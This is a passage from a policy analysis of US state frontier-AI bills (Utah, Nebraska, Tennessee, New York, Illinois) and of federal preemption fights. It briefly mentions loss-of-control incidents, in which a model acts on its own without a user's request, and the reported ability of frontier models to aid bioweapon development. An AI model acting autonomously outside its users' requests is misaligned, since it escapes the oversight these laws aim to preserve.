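- **Tennessee.** They again appear to have shared a law firm. They also ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a poll they had commissioned.

These records show that the two groups coordinated and were involved before the bills became public. They do not show that the donation led Fiefia to sponsor the Utah bill. The bill's eleven pages would have taken time to prepare, so he had probably agreed to sponsor it before he received the money. Opponents still cited the donation's size and its arrival days before he filed a donor's preferred bill. The Washington Examiner calls the Nebraska sum considerable for state lobbying but gives no figure for what Google or the business groups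 spent there.

The polls are weaker evidence than their headline numbers suggest. In Utah, 90% of voters favored making AI developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", and 71% worried more that the state would regulate AI too little than too much. The press release overstates the first result by calling it 90% support for "the bill". The question left out the bill's costs and its opponents' arguments. It also asked about catastrophic risk and protecting children together, so the poll can't show how many people would have supported the frontier provisions alone.

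The press release does not name the poll's sponsor. The poll is probably the one that, according to the Examiner, Encode commissioned and then used in mass text messages urging Utahns to press their representatives. Storer cited a very similarly worded survey of 500 registered voters in Nebraska but did not say who had paid for it. In that survey, 85% were in favor, and 61% feared too little regulation while 19% feared too much.

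Critics used the groups' funding to argue that Democratic donors were bringing AI regulation into Republican states. At the Nebraska hearing, a state employee speaking for himself complained about "cloning California's failed policies". Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied in the Examiner that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties at every level of government. The Secure AI Project said that elected officials often approach it because the public wants limits on AI. Storer answered that the bill banned no technology and only called for the largest companies to tell the public what they were doing about serious risks.

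The donors' politics matter little to whether a 15-day reporting deadline is a good idea, and the sponsors were Republicans who could have declined the draft. The critics' complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the Secure AI Project asks AI companies for transparency while keeping its own donors private. This makes the charge of hidden influence hard to rebut.

### The White House and HB 286

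HB 286 progressed normally at first. By January 28 it had a Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, and a substitute text, the second version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The substitute created an account, funded partly by fines, to pay for enforcement and left developers' main duties unchanged.

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a memo that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no change would satisfy them, according to Model Republic, which draws on reporting by Axios.

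Model Republic found this hard to reconcile with the stated policy of David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks had said he wanted to stop a patchwork of state rules, would leave child safety laws alone and was concerned with the most onerous measures. HB 286 followed an existing state law, had a child protection plan and exempted small companies. It also let Utah's AI office accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules. The argument is persuasive on consistency, but someone who believes only Congress should regulate frontier models would object to HB 286 however closely it matched California's law.

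Some Republicans resisted the pressure. A week after the memo, Utah Governor Spencer Cox said states must have a role in regulating AI, including for child safety. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states signed a letter defending state action on AI. Fiefia thus had allies well beyond Utah, although the signers were a very small share of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators.

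HB 286 did not become law, and Utah is not on AEI's October 2026 list of states with frontier laws. The memo arrived with about three weeks left in Utah's 45-day annual session. It very likely hurt the bill, because it went to a leader with influence over the Senate's agenda and ruled out an amendment, the usual remedy. How much it mattered is less certain, because many bills run out of time in a short session even without opposition from Washington.

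### How Nebraska and Tennessee dropped the frontier provisions

Nebraska's committee voted 7–0 to advance LB 1083, but with an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text with another senator's chatbot bill, LB 939.

The new text was stricter than LB 1083 on chatbots. It created a fiduciary duty that would require companies offering humanlike chatbots to put users' interests above their own profit. It barred minors from humanlike features and let individuals and parents sue for up to $10,000 per incident, or their actual losses if greater. The senators were willing to regulate technology companies heavily, so a general dislike of regulation cannot explain why they removed the frontier provisions.

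Even the amended bill failed when the legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). But legislators amended parts of the bill that Google had supported into another bill, LB 525, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026).

Tennessee's bill got further. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council in April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the current version incorporated its feedback. Two months earlier, the White House had refused to discuss changes to Utah's bill. It is unclear exactly what the White House asked for in Tennessee. StateScoop lists the revenue thresholds among the amendments that narrowed the bill, but LegiList's earlier summary already includes them.

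Industry objected at about the same time. On April 6 NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told a Senate committee that the bill imposed vague mandates and third-party audits, raised First Amendment problems and would burden startups. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, stated its opposition on April 10 (Mann, 2026). Three days later the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (2026) warned House members about fines for companies that failed to publish "an approved safety plan".

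Two of these descriptions overstate the bill. It required companies to describe how they used outside parties to assess risk, but set no standard or schedule for an audit. LegiList's summary includes no state power to approve a plan. The point about startups is fairer for the chatbot provisions, since a young company can reach $25 million in revenue, but does not apply to the frontier provisions, which have a $500 million threshold.

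On April 16 Zachary moved an amendment that rewrote his own bill. According to the summary in the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), the new version kept the child safety plan, the reports on incidents involving children and the $50,000 fine. It removed the requirement that frontier developers publish a safety framework, along with every other provision on catastrophic risk. The House adopted the amendment 92–1 and passed the bill 94–0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

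The Senate received the bill on April 20 and took no further recorded action. In a June research plan on AI and child safety, the State of Tennessee (2026) called it "the bill that did not pass". The legislature was generally cautious about AI bills that spring. It passed two other bills, both on chatbots, only after turning them into requests for studies. One of these bills had originally proposed making certain kinds of AI training a felony.

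Nobody has explained publicly why Zachary gave up the frontier provisions. The White House's review, the trade groups' letters and a wish to save the popular half of the bill are all plausible reasons, and more than one may have contributed. Combining frontier AI and child safety in one bill made the decision easier, because he could remove the frontier provisions and still have a child safety bill to pass.

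### The Transparency Coalition's open templates

The Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, openly offers model bills that any legislator can use, on chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content, the use of people's likenesses, and liability for harm. Encode and the Secure AI Project have instead worked with individual sponsors, and readers have to infer the draft behind their three bills from leftover headings and wrong section numbers.

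Publishing a template makes influence much easier to trace, since a reporter or an opposing legislator can compare the bill with the model. It also weakens the charge that a group secretly wrote the bill, though ALEC's experience suggests that critics will object to published models too. Authorship can still be unclear in some cases. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition testified for LB 939, the chatbot bill that replaced LB 1083 in committee, but his testimony does not show that the coalition wrote it.

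The coalition's model bills have less to do with catastrophic risk. They include labeling and likeness rules for what AI produces and rules for chatbots. A liability law could reach frontier developers by making them pay for harm their AI models cause, and SB 1047 relied partly on new liability. But such a law's effect would depend on whether injured people could prove that the model caused the harm. The Nebraska substitution set back efforts to reduce catastrophic risk, even though the replacement was tougher on companies.

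### Do these groups raise or lower the demands?

The bills the groups promoted went further than SB 53. All three would have required reports on dangerous incidents in which nobody was hurt. The Utah and Tennessee bills would have tripled the maximum fine for repeat violations, and the Nebraska bill would have let the Attorney General keep the definitions current. None of the three states had a frontier AI law, so the bills would have greatly increased what they required of developers.

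The bills were much weaker than SB 1047, and none of them required a third-party audit, set minimum safety measures or let the state stop a release. Supporters presented this as a strength. Storer told her committee that a company already doing the right thing would find compliance "straightforward and simple", and Model Republic called Utah's bill light-touch. If advocates in state after state describe SB 53's approach as mild common sense, they help make it the normal level of regulation, and a later sponsor who wants audits will have to explain why that level is inadequate.

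However, the groups do not treat SB 53 as a permanent limit. The Secure AI Project also had a part in Illinois's SB 315, which does require outside evaluation. The modest bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee more likely reflect what the groups thought a Republican legislature would pass. The groups were too optimistic, since the bills' frontier provisions failed in all three states.

The AI safety groups' lobbying has therefore not changed any developer's legal duties in these states. The unanimous votes in Nebraska and Tennessee do not measure support for the frontier provisions, because legislators removed those provisions before voting. A sponsor could test that support by introducing the catastrophic risk provisions as a separate bill. That bill would lose the backing of parents' groups and perhaps churches, but a committee could no longer pass it by turning it into a different bill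 that already had supporters.

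## Companies' push for identical frontier laws in New York and Illinois

In the spring of 2026, legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee removed the frontier provisions from bills modeled on California's SB 53. In the same months, Illinois passed a law that goes further than SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul had replaced a stricter bill with wording from SB 53. In both New York and Illinois, companies wanted a law that matched California's.

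### Why a developer might want the same law everywhere

A frontier developer usually offers the same model in every state, so it tends to design its safety program around the strictest rule that applies anywhere. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the company will build a single process that meets the 72-hour deadline. If a third state also chooses 72 hours, the company has to do little more than send another copy. If that state instead chooses 24 hours, or defines an incident differently, the company has to change the process.

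Companies that want identical state laws may still disagree about how strict those laws should be. A company that dislikes regulation can support the weakest law already in force and then oppose every addition as a threat to uniformity. A company that already publishes a safety framework and pays for outside testing may prefer a stricter law, because its competitors would have to bear the same costs. It may also hope that a moderate standard will satisfy voters who would otherwise demand something harsher.

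An identical second law gives the public less than it seems to. Lapowsky points out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that large developers already have to follow SB 53 in California, so a copy in New York would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish them. Copying a state privacy law does more for the public, because people in a state without one have no rights under another state's law.

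### Where the companies and trade groups stand

Bordelon (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without waiting for Congress. OpenAI calls this plan "reverse federalism". Lehane said he had modeled it on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, partly because they did not let people sue.

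OpenAI has changed its position on what the common text should contain. In August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that had joined European or federal safety frameworks as complying with California's rules. In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, it endorsed a bill that would require audits.

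By July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the essential elements of a state law, along with safety frameworks and incident reports. Lehane warned that going beyond these risked "policy creep". He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to the federal government. In September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on child safety and one on biological threats, according to Forkast (2026).

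Anthropic also supports matching laws but is more willing to let each state add to them. Terms.Law (2026), a California lawyer's commentary, describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state requires a little more than the one before. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, backed Illinois's audit requirement, and then supported language in a Massachusetts bond bill that would make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

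New York fits this description less well. Terms.Law counts it as one of the steps up, but the support Global Relay reports from Anthropic and OpenAI was for the final deal, which was stronger than SB 53 but much weaker than the bill the legislature had passed.

The trade associations have been more hostile than either company. TechNet opposed SB 53 unless California amended it, and later objected to Illinois's audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Tennessee's HB 1898, but that bill combined SB 53's rules with a child protection plan, so its opposition does not show whether it would accept SB 53 alone.

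The American Innovators Network represents startups and small AI companies and is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It fought New York's frontier law and, according to Lapowsky, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in the state. By May 2026 it was opposing additions to the common text in Illinois, where its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, told senators that California, New York and Illinois should all follow the same framework.

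### The RAISE Act's three texts

Legislators weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before passing it. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, originally wanted the bill to require developers to have a safety plan, get a third party to audit that plan, protect employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office thought existing labor law covered most of what the whistleblower section did. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit requirement as one that New York passed and then dropped in negotiations, but the bill that passed did not contain one.

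The bill still demanded far more than SB 53, which was not yet law when New York's legislators voted in June 2025. As printed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment, and the Attorney General could seek fines and court orders requiring them to comply.

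A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. If legislative leaders agree to her changes, she signs the original bill and they promise to pass a second law, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes. If they refuse, she can veto the bill. On December 9, 2025, Hochul sent her proposal, which struck the entire text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with SB 53 almost word for word.

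Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, after a compromise. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the text she signed was still the June bill, without the agreed revisions. December news reports about "the law" were therefore mostly describing changes that had not yet been enacted.

The chapter amendment, S 8828, carried out that promise. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It repealed the strict June text and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so it appears to have been in force for about a week.

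The comparison below uses the text of S 8828 in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025, signed in December | S 8828, signed in March 2026 | Compared with the passed bill | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Mostly weaker | Same |
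| Releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | Weaker | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Slightly stronger | Stronger |
| Incidents to report | Includes events that show a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody is hurt | Mostly events that cause death or injury | Weaker | Same |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker | Stronger for repeat violations |
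| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Adds a new office that can make rules, funded by developers | Mostly stronger | Stronger |

The change in threshold matters most for companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. A startup with $2 billion from investors and almost no revenue would have had the June bill's full duties if it built a frontier model. Under S 8828, it would have only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer and would face no fine for ignoring them.

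Critics made a similar complaint about distillation, which means using a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June bill's definition of a frontier model included distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but S 8828's definition does not. One of Lapowsky's sources said that the governor's version let China "off the hook", since the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models this way. The June bill might not have covered DeepSeek either, because it put duties only on developers who had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled one cheap model would have been exempt.

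Sponsors and reporters mention the 72-hour deadline more than any other improvement on SB 53. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. But S 8828 also copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That definition is narrower than the June bill's, which counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The June bill would arguably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which S 8828 and SB 53 do not cover.

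Legislators also changed SB 53's wording on safety frameworks. In California a framework describes how the developer "approaches" each risk, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The New York wording could help the Attorney General challenge a vague framework, though it sets no minimum level of safety.

The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, may matter more over time. It can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. Large developers must register with it every two years, identify their major owners and pay its costs. But the June bill let the Attorney General see an almost unredacted copy of a developer's safety protocol on request, while S 8828 only allows the office to consider asking for frameworks later. S 8828 also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

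The sponsors called the result a victory. Senator Andrew Gounardes said it was the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The law goes further than SB 53 on deadlines, repeat fines and oversight, but it lacks almost everything that distinguished the bill the legislature passed from a disclosure law.

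### Who asked for SB 53's wording in New York?

Julie Samuels, president of New York City's technology trade group, Tech:NYC, publicly called for the state to "streamline" its framework with California's and said that two matching laws would amount to a national standard. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quotes her statement. It is also the best evidence of what Hochul proposed, because its reporters had seen a copy of the draft. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed the substitution through people who had reviewed the document.

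In November, two other groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, were urging Hochul to reject the bill altogether, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). WSHU (2025) reported that lobbyists for AI companies focused on the ban on risky releases, which they called vague and a threat to innovation.

Hochul gave a similar reason. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk", which the bill never defined. Her draft deleted the ban, but she could have proposed a definition instead, such as a list of test results that would rule out a release.

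Hochul may also have gone further than the local industry wanted. Two people who had read her draft told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's during earlier talks, and that the draft ignored those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the group thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California a positive step.

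OpenAI's role is harder to establish. Bordelon reports that California and New York acted after "substantial input" from its lobbyists, and Lehane counts both laws as successes for his plan. But lobbyists have an interest in claiming credit, and none of these accounts shows that OpenAI supplied the draft. Since SB 53 was a public statute, the governor's staff could have copied it without help.

The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores held one too, which raised $250,000. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a super PAC called Leading the Future ran its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Lapowsky's sources speculated, as a "gut reaction", that the super PAC had scared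 the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations do not affect her decisions.

Tech:NYC asked for California's wording, OpenAI wanted the same outcome, and Hochul turned the idea into a complete replacement of the bill. Route Fifty's sources expected a veto if neither side compromised, which made it hard for legislators to refuse.

### Illinois: from SB 3261 to SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored two frontier bills in Illinois in 2026. The earlier one, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has the same title as Tennessee's HB 1898 and the same million-user threshold for a "covered chatbot". It belongs to the family of bills that Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. But it also required annual third-party audits and banned using or deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic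 risk". This supports the view that the bills elsewhere were milder because of what their backers thought Republican legislatures would pass.

Anthropic supported SB 3261 and opposed SB 3444, the liability shield that OpenAI backed. SB 3261 requires companies to write plans, follow them and report incidents, and lets the state fine them for violations. This is more limited than Fortune's description of the bill, which said it would make developers liable if their models caused a child severe distress or injury.

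Edly-Allen then backed SB 315, which came out of negotiations among the main interested groups, according to Capitol News Illinois. Its text probably drew on an earlier Illinois bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one from early February with the same title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. That bill closely followed California's SB 53 and would also have created a public computing service called ILCompute, much like the CalCompute service planned in the California law.

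The next table compares the two Edly-Allen bills. For SB 315, it uses the version the Senate passed, from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 3261 | SB 315 | SB 315 compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Stronger |
| Releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | Same |
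| Child protection plan | Required | None | Same |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Report it if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No report | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Stronger |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Stronger for repeat violations |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Forbidden | Similar |

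Most of Illinois's SB 315 matches California's SB 53. It has the same thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for a safety framework, and it uses California's word "approaches" where New York's law uses "handles". From New York, Illinois adopted the 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations, the registration requirement and the fees that pay for oversight. It did not adopt New York's power to add reporting requirements by regulation.

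Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audits, stronger whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI rules as the law's distinctive features. Only the audits are clearly new. SB 315 makes large developers run an anonymous channel for employees' reports, as SB 53 already does, and both laws protect only staff who deal with critical safety incidents. The whistleblower provisions do go further than New York, which has none.

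The ban on local rules also resembles California's. SB 315 declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so Chicago could not pass its own frontier law. New York's law does not mention local rules.

### What the Illinois audit checks

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The process works like this:

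1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
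3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The report explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

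A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that breaks its framework.

The auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised, not whether the model is safe, and a bad report does not stop a release. If the framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can find that the company skipped the test on one model, which outsiders might not otherwise have learned. If the framework promises only to "consider biological risks as appropriate", the company could pass with very little testing.

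SB 3261 dealt with this problem better. It required the auditor to point out any part of a plan that was too unclear to check, and it let the Attorney General inspect the full report. SB 315 does not require auditors to point out unclear parts, and it lets the developer redact the copy that officials see.

Even so, Illinois's annual outside audit makes false statements riskier for companies, and California and New York have no such requirement. Under California's SB 53, a company mostly reports on itself, and the Attorney General needs a whistleblower, a leak or an investigation to learn that a report is wrong.

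### The hearings and votes

Edly-Allen's new bill became public on May 13, 2026, as part of a package of eight. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it, according to a Capitol News Illinois article carried by CNHI. OpenAI again argued for a national standard limited to the most capable models and the worst harms. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told senators that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

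Most of the argument was over the audit requirement. Kudon, of the American Innovators Network, called it expensive for startups with few or no lawyers and said it broke with the principle that three states should follow the same framework. At a hearing on May 20, TechNet's Ninia Linero objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

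Kudon's cost argument against the audit is weak, because the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His point about the definition of a frontier model is stronger. A startup that fine-tunes a large open model may have to include the computation someone else used to train it, and could then qualify as a frontier developer. It would have to publish short transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need an audit. Linero's objection is harder to dismiss, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards and nothing comparable yet exists for frontier safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to develop such standards.

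The Republican Senate leader, John Curran, complained on May 13 that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Amendments the following week set out who may conduct an audit, what it must include and how the auditor must protect company secrets. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, added the registration and fees, and made clear that the act creates no civil liability.

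The state emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans contributed to these amendments. The public account does not link each change to the group that requested it. The rules on auditors' qualifications address Curran's complaint, but any of the four could have asked for the extra year.

The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and MultiState reports that legislators then passed it "overwhelmingly". Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't need a framework or audit under it until 2028.

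### Why the results differed

In both New York and Illinois, SB 53's text replaced a stricter bill. New York's legislature had already passed its stricter bill when the governor replaced it, while Illinois dropped its own, SB 3261, before either chamber voted on it. SB 3261 would have banned dangerous releases and required reports on some incidents in which nobody was hurt, and SB 315 does neither. SB 53's text weakened New York's bill, but Illinois negotiators built on that text and kept the audit requirement, so the final Illinois law requires more outside checking than SB 53.

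Hochul's power to demand changes after passage explains much of what happened in New York. The sponsors had won the vote but still had to choose between her terms and a probable veto. Pritzker made no comparable demand in public, although Illinois's constitution also lets a governor return a bill with recommended changes. The two governors therefore differed in how they acted as well as in the powers they had. But Pritzker's restraint cannot explain how the audit got into the Illinois bill.

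Timing helps explain why Illinois's bill includes an audit requirement and New York's law does not. New York's legislators wrote their bill before California's SB 53 became law. By December 2025, SB 53 had been signed and was acceptable to much of the industry, so Hochul had a ready-made alternative. Illinois began after large developers had started complying with SB 53. A legislator there could add one duty to a familiar text, and opponents had to object to the audit specifically because they could no longer argue that frontier regulation was unworkable. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, since New York's negotiators also started from SB 53 in December and agreed on a text without an audit requirement.

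Company support is the clearest difference between the two cases. In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed the law once Hochul and the legislature had agreed to weaken it. In Illinois, they testified for SB 315 while its audit requirement was still in dispute. NYU Stern describes a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Trade groups could hardly argue that audits would cripple frontier developers when two leading developers had accepted them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by the company's endorsement.

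OpenAI's reasons for changing its position are less clear. It had backed the liability shield only a month earlier, and experts told Fortune that the shield was unlikely to pass. Lehane told Bordelon that relatively strong rules could help halt growing public opposition to AI. The company may also have expected Illinois to pass some law and preferred a compliance audit to SB 3261's ban on risky releases. Anthropic had already supported SB 3261, which included audits, so its testimony for SB 315 was no surprise.

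More capable models made the danger easier to explain. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Wisor cited the companies' own findings on biological weapons at the Illinois hearing. These new capabilities may have helped Illinois's bill, but they were not enough in Nebraska and Tennessee, where legislators heard about the same dangers that spring and removed their frontier provisions. The Hugging Face hack became an argument for stronger laws only after the Illinois legislature had finished its work.

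The record best fits two explanations, company support and timing, which are hard to separate. Large developers could accept an audit more easily once they were already following SB 53 and the audit was the only addition. The Massachusetts proposal would require more, because independent evaluators would assess the catastrophic risk itself. Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI has accepted audits but wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, so it could oppose the proposal and still defend everything in the Illinois law.

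## State networks and the fight over federal preemption

Congress can override state laws on matters that cross state lines, including laws on frontier AI. This is called preemption, and since May 2025 members of Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. Many of the state legislators who share bill text with each other have joined forces to resist. They can't introduce bills in Congress, so they send letters instead.

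### The ten-year moratorium

On May 13, 2025, a House committee took up a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI, without setting federal rules in their place. No state had a law on frontier AI yet. The ban would almost certainly have made California's SB 53, the frontier AI law Governor Newsom signed that September, unenforceable until 2035.

Maroney's working group had just lost its convener, but its members began preparing a letter. Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester told Privacy Daily that she was approaching Republicans who had signed the group's December 2024 letter, including Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and legislators from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana. Republican signatures mattered because the US senators Privacy Daily interviewed split largely along party lines over preemption. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called a "hodgepodge"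 of state rules a bad outcome. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, said the case for preemption would be better if Congress had passed bipartisan AI legislation of its own.

In June, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent the Senate a letter against the moratorium, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, led by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. The letter was organized by advocacy groups including Encode, the Transparency Coalition and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy. Encode, which helped write state frontier bills, was also recruiting legislators to defend the power to pass them.

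Supporters of the moratorium tried shortening it to five years. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The defense bill and the executive order

That autumn, supporters tried to put a moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual bill that Congress treats as essential. President Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). NCSL opposed preemption in its 2025 AI directive. Congress dropped the provision.

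Trump then acted alone. The executive order he signed in December 2025 has three main parts, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome".
- The Commerce Department must list state rules it considers a problem.
- States with AI laws could lose money from federal grant programs, including one for broadband.

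The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one depends on lawsuits and financial pressure. In mid-June 2026, ABC News found no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Mary Edly-Allen, whose audit bill was then awaiting the Illinois governor's decision, dismissed the threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." By then the White House memo against Utah's HB 286 had probably done more than the task force to stop a frontier AI law.

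The order could still deter legislators in states that rely heavily on federal broadband money. This effect would be hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

### How much the letters mattered

Defeating the moratorium may be the most important thing any of these networks has done for frontier rules, since California, New York and Illinois passed their laws afterwards. But StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* lists attorneys general and privacy advocates alongside state legislators as major opponents of the moratorium. In a 2026 letter published as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, more than 130 organizations wrote that Congress removed preemption from the defense bill after "state legislators, attorneys general, and the public revolted". None of these accounts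 separates NCSL's lobbying from that of the other opponents.

Public opinion also favored AI rules. A congressional letter of November 26, 2025, from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans and independents, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. A senator who opposed the moratorium could have been responding to voters, to a home-state attorney general or to the letter.

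Senate support for state regulation was probably weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Several Republican senators had favored the idea of a ban in May, so some of them must have voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. They had not necessarily changed their minds about preemption, and the attempt to pass it through the defense bill came only months later.

Attorneys general have an advantage over legislators in arguing against preemption, because they enforce the laws that Congress would override and can name cases they would have to drop. Legislators have a different advantage, since a letter with 130 Republican names on it made it harder to present preemption as a party position. Those signers were only about 3% of the country's Republican state legislators, so the letter is better evidence that the opposition was bipartisan than that it was widespread.

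### ALEC's principles point both ways

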